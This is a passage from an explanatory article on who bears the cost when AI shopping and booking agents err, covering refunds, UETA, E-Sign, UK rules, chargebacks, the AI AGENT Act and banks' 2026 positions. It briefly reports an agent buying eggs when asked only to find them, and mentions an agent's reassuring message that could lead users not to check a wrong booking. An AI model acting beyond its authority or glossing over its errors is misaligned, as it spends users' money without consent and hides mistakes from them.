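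After that, refunds depend on the fare conditions. Choosing the wrong price tier can therefore remove the means of correcting other errors. If an agent mistakenly picks a non-refundable room and also books the wrong night, the non-refundable rate makes the wrong date expensive to fix.

Airlines generally correct a misspelt name cheaply, since the same person is still travelling. They treat a change of passenger as a transfer, which many don't allow, and some low-cost carriers charge more for one than the ticket cost. But in the EU, a traveller can transfer a package holiday to anyone who meets its conditions. Seven days' notice is always enough, and the travellers have to pay any costs of the transfer.

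### Money sent to the wrong person

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations, a bank that sends a transfer using the account details the payer entered is not liable if those details were wrong. It must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, and it may charge for doing so. If the recipient refuses to return the money, the payer may have to sue.

British banks must reimburse many people whom fraudsters tricked into making a transfer, but this requirement does not cover honest mistakes. If Ana's agent pays João the plumber instead of João her cousin, she will probably have to rely on the plumber to return the money.

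| Purchase | Usual way to undo it | When that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goods | Cancel before dispatch or return within the deadline | The parcel went to the wrong address, or a US shop accepts no returns |
| Fresh food | Ask the shop for a refund | The shop refuses |
| Flight, wrong date | Cancel within any free period, then follow the fare conditions | The fare allows no changes |
| Flight, wrong name | Ask the airline for a correction | The ticket is for a different person |
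| Hotel room | Cancel before the deadline in the rate | The rate is non-refundable |
| Event ticket | Resell or transfer it, if the organiser allows | The ticket is tied to the buyer, or nobody wants it |
| Bank transfer | Ask the bank to try to recover the money | The recipient keeps it |

### The Silvas' wrong date, found at three different times

Suppose the agent books the Silvas' tickets for Sunday 14 March six weeks ahead at £150 each, the same price as for Saturday. Changing the date costs £50 a person plus any rise in the fare. Saturday seats cost £190 a week after booking and £400 on the day. These prices are invented, but this fare structure is common.

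| When they notice | Extra cost if the fare allows changes for a fee | Extra cost if it allows no changes or refunds |
|---|---|---|
| After an hour | £0 with free 24-hour cancellation, otherwise £100 | £0 with free 24-hour cancellation, otherwise £300 |
| After a week | £180 | £380 |
| At the airport on Saturday | £600 | £800 |

In the last column, the Silvas abandon their original tickets and buy new ones. In the middle column, each later figure includes a £100 change fee. If Ana had meant free changes when she asked for "a fare that allows changes", she would have paid only the difference in fare, £80 after a week and £500 at the airport.

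All of this applies only if Saturday's flight still has seats. If it doesn't, the couple can fly on Sunday, since their tickets are still valid. They might have to pay for a night in a hotel and miss the family party they were travelling for. If the agent had made the opposite mistake and booked Friday 12 March, they would have arrived at the airport a day after their flight left. Many airlines also cancel the return flight when a passenger misses the outward one.

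Six weeks is long enough for the Silvas to fix the problem cheaply if they look. A reassuring message from the agent doesn't change the order, but it can cost them money by giving them a reason not to open the email on the first day.

Stopping at the confirmation makes sense when mistakes are cheap to undo. The invented agent from earlier sections got ten of its 98 confirmed orders wrong. If each mistake costs £4 in return postage, the average cost is about 41p per confirmed order, which many people would accept to avoid checking. The average rises to about £18 if each mistake costs £180, and to about £61 if each costs £600. At those rates, it is worth spending a minute to check the date on a flight booking.

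### Whose side the confirmation is on

If Ana asks the travel site for a refund, the site's best evidence is the confirmation it sent her, which shows an order for 14 March with her details and her payment card. If she received it weeks ago and didn't object, the site can point to that too.

A confirmation email is useful in a dispute about whether the seller filled the order correctly. If Ana's email had shown 13 March and the airline had then issued tickets for the 14th, she would have strong evidence that the seller was at fault. But the Silvas' dispute is about whether the order matched their request, and on that question the email is at most evidence against the agent.

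Some order emails do not establish a contract. Amazon's British order email, for example, "does not confirm acceptance of your offer to buy". This wording protects the seller, but it can also help the buyer, because under English law she can normally withdraw her offer until the seller accepts it.

### Whether an agent's mistake binds its user

Every US state except New York has adopted some version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, or UETA, a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to records without a person reviewing each step. Both a web agent and a seller's automated checkout seem to fit this definition. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

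The Silvas therefore cannot escape the booking merely because neither of them saw it. The case is harder when an agent buys something after its user told it not to, as in the shirt example. One reading treats the agent as the user's tool, and UETA's official comments support this by attributing a program's actions to the person who uses it. On this reading, someone who gives software a saved card and lets it shop would bear the risk.

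The other reading starts from the federal E-Sign Act, which recognises contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A lawyer could argue that an action against that person's explicit instructions isn't attributable to them. UETA's drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that act autonomously instead of following preset instructions, and they left courts room to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. The reading that treats the agent as a tool looks stronger when the agent simply gets a date wrong, because the Silvas did authorise it to buy two seats.

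Section 10 of UETA lets a person undo some errors. It applies when an individual makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, and it has four conditions:

1. The seller's system gave the individual no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
2. On learning of the error, she promptly tells the seller about it and that she did not intend to be bound.
3. She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroys it if the seller asks her to.
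4. She has not used it or benefited from it.

Ana could meet the last three conditions by writing to the travel site as soon as she noticed the date and leaving the tickets unused. Her claim would probably fail on the first, because the site showed a review page with "Sunday 14 March 2027" on it before the agent pressed the last button. A page like that is the usual way to give a buyer the chance to correct an error.

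Section 10 may also not cover Ana at all, because her agent clicked the wrong day and she didn't. The official comments treat a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error and leave it to the general law of mistake. Her lawyer could reply that if the agent's click counts as hers when making the contract, it should also count as hers when undoing it. That argument is fair, but the review page is still a problem for her because it offered a chance to correct the error.

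British law has a similar result. The Electronic Commerce Regulations 2002 require online sellers to give customers a way to identify and correct input errors before they order. If a seller doesn't, the customer can rescind the contract unless a court orders otherwise. An ordinary checkout with a review page meets the requirement, even if only a web agent processed that page.

The general law of mistake offers little more help. In the United States, a mistake by one side can make a contract voidable if the other side had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A grocer might suspect a mistake in a household's order for 15,000 bananas, but an airline would have no reason to suspect one in a booking for a Sunday flight. The United Nations trade law commission, UNCITRAL, included a comparable test in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, under which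 it matters whether the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect the system's action.

A signed mandate could change this result. If the travel site had received one with a limit of 13 March and still sold tickets for the 14th, it would have had reason to know about the mistake.

### Unauthorised charges and mistaken ones

People who can't get a refund from the seller often turn to their bank or card company. US law protects them well against unauthorised charges but helps much less with purchases they authorised and regret.

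A credit card charge is unauthorised if someone without actual, implied or apparent authority used the card and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder is then liable for at most $50. The Silvas' agent had authority to buy plane tickets, so the charge for the Sunday flight doesn't fit the definition.

A cardholder can also dispute a billing error within 60 days of the statement. Billing errors include goods and services that the seller did not deliver as agreed. But the Silvas' agent agreed to 14 March, so if the airline is ready to fly them on that day, it has delivered as agreed and can use the confirmation to prove it.

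Fowler's egg purchase is a closer case, because he had asked OpenAI's Operator only to find eggs. He could argue that the agent had no actual authority to buy them. The card company could answer that he gave the agent apparent authority by logging it in to an account with a saved card, and that he received the eggs.

For debit cards and bank transfers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally does not protect a consumer against transfers by a person to whom she gave her card, code or other means of access, until she tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. Congress wrote the rule for people who lend a card to a relative. It fits badly when software holds the login, because software is not a "person" under the Act. One can read the Act as making the agent's transfers the consumer's own, or as treating the company behind the agent as the person with access. She could lose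 on either reading, though she would have a better case if a criminal had taken control of the agent.

In a white paper, the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, concludes that the Act's limits on consumers' liability may not protect them when an agent makes the mistake. The association's press release also lists possible gaps in the credit card rules. Its members have an interest in the question because they would have to refund customers if the law were more generous, but here the association is pointing out a risk to those customers.

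Card networks also have their own procedure for reversing payments, called chargeback. In a British case about an American Express customer who had cancelled a membership and received no refund, the Financial Ombudsman Service explained that chargeback follows the network's strict rules. The card issuer does not have to attempt one, although it is good practice when the claim has a reasonable chance of success. The case did not involve an agent, but a claim that "my software chose the wrong day" would need to fit one of the network's listed reasons, and a seller with an accurate confirmation would have a good reply.

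### What the AI AGENT Act would change

The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill, would give agents duties towards their users. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an agent, and in effect the company that provides it, would have to follow the user's instructions and expectations, keep real-time records and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Users could not waive these duties. The Federal Trade Commission could remove a provider from its register or seek civil penalties.

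That standard resembles what a client can expect from a human travel agent. If a travel agent carelessly books the wrong day, the airline can usually hold the client to the ticket, and the client can claim the loss from the travel agent. An AI agent has no money and no legal personality, so the user would have to make a similar claim against its provider, whose terms of service may limit the provider's liability.

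Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user and how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the losses when an agent acts without authority. In one of the firm's examples, a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and it makes a much more expensive booking than the user expected.

The bill also does not address agents that control a user's browser and deal with a site as if they were the user, as most of the agents in the tests described above do. It would give registered agents a separate entrance to large platforms. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the bill defines a registered agent as one whose authority is transparent, documented, limited and revocable. A password saved in a browser is revocable, but it meets the other conditions poorly.

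Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 21 July 2026. The official record shows that it was referred the same day to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and Davis Wright Tremaine described it as pending there. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends at the start of January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

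Experts disagree about how much new law agents need. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks that existing rules on unauthorised payments and cancelled contracts "do not map neatly onto autonomous conduct". GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers, thinks existing law can allocate liability but practical proof of the authority a user gave is missing. GLEIF's business is identity systems, so this diagnosis suits its interests. Better proof would settle the shirt dispute more easily than the Silvas', because everyone can agree that Ana authorised a purchase for the 13th and that the agent bought the 14th, and still disagree about who should pay.

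### What banks and card networks said in autumn 2026

In September, six banks, including Bank of America, Capital One and ING, published principles for purchases by agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reported that the banks want each transaction to carry a record of what the customer asked for, what authority she gave, and what happened before and after the payment. This record would include the customer's request, which a confirmation lacks. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, pointed out that payment companies were already going ahead with the technology while the banks called for standards.

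KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, an October report by the Utah broadcaster, summarised the banks' position that a customer who authorised an agent to buy may have to pay even if it misunderstood her. The banks were describing a risk under unsettled rules, and no court had decided the point.

In October, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said within a week that outside AI agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Meta's Muse dozens of times a week. The banks still let authorised services read balances, and Bank of America was writing liability rules with agent developers. Those rules could matter more to customers than the principles if they make developers pay for their agents' mistakes.

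In November, United Airlines banned agents from booking flights over similar concerns. Bot Mutiny's *United Bans AI Agents; OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports the airline's warning that agents may cause unintended purchases, change accounts or spend a customer's air miles. The ban covers travel agencies and comparison sites as well as United's own website.

The card networks have concentrated on identifying agents. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports that the two networks and Ant International, a payments company, launched a joint effort in September to agree on how to recognise trusted agents. Each company keeps its own risk controls. The effort would do more to prevent fraud than to prevent orders with a field filled in wrongly, because a trusted agent can still click on the wrong column of a calendar.

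EMVCo, the body that sets technical standards for card payments, came closer to addressing the problem with a draft framework that same month. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) says the framework focuses on purchases in which "intent needs to be managed over time". EMVCo asked for comments by 30 September and presented the draft as a basis for possible specifications, but there are no binding rules yet.

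American Express was slower than its rivals to explore purchases by agents. Payments Dive reported that Stefan Olofsson, who manages the company's global network, said this was intentional.

The company may nevertheless protect its customers best when an agent makes a mistake. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November, says it is the only card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. Kiplinger does not give the conditions, so a customer should check which agents and mistakes are covered before relying on the protection. For customers of other card providers, the article quotes Aaron Painter, who runs the identity verification company Nametag: "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility."

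In July, Emerging Payments Association Asia's *Asia Pacific's Payments Industry Moves to Write Global Rulebook* (2026) announced a working group with HSBC and acknowledged that the region, too, had no agreed standard for who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate. It discusses the British scheme for fraudulent transfers as one model, in which the sending and receiving payment companies each pay half of the refund. According to a legal analysis the association cites, a similar rule for agents could bring significant costs because they can authorise so many payments so quickly.
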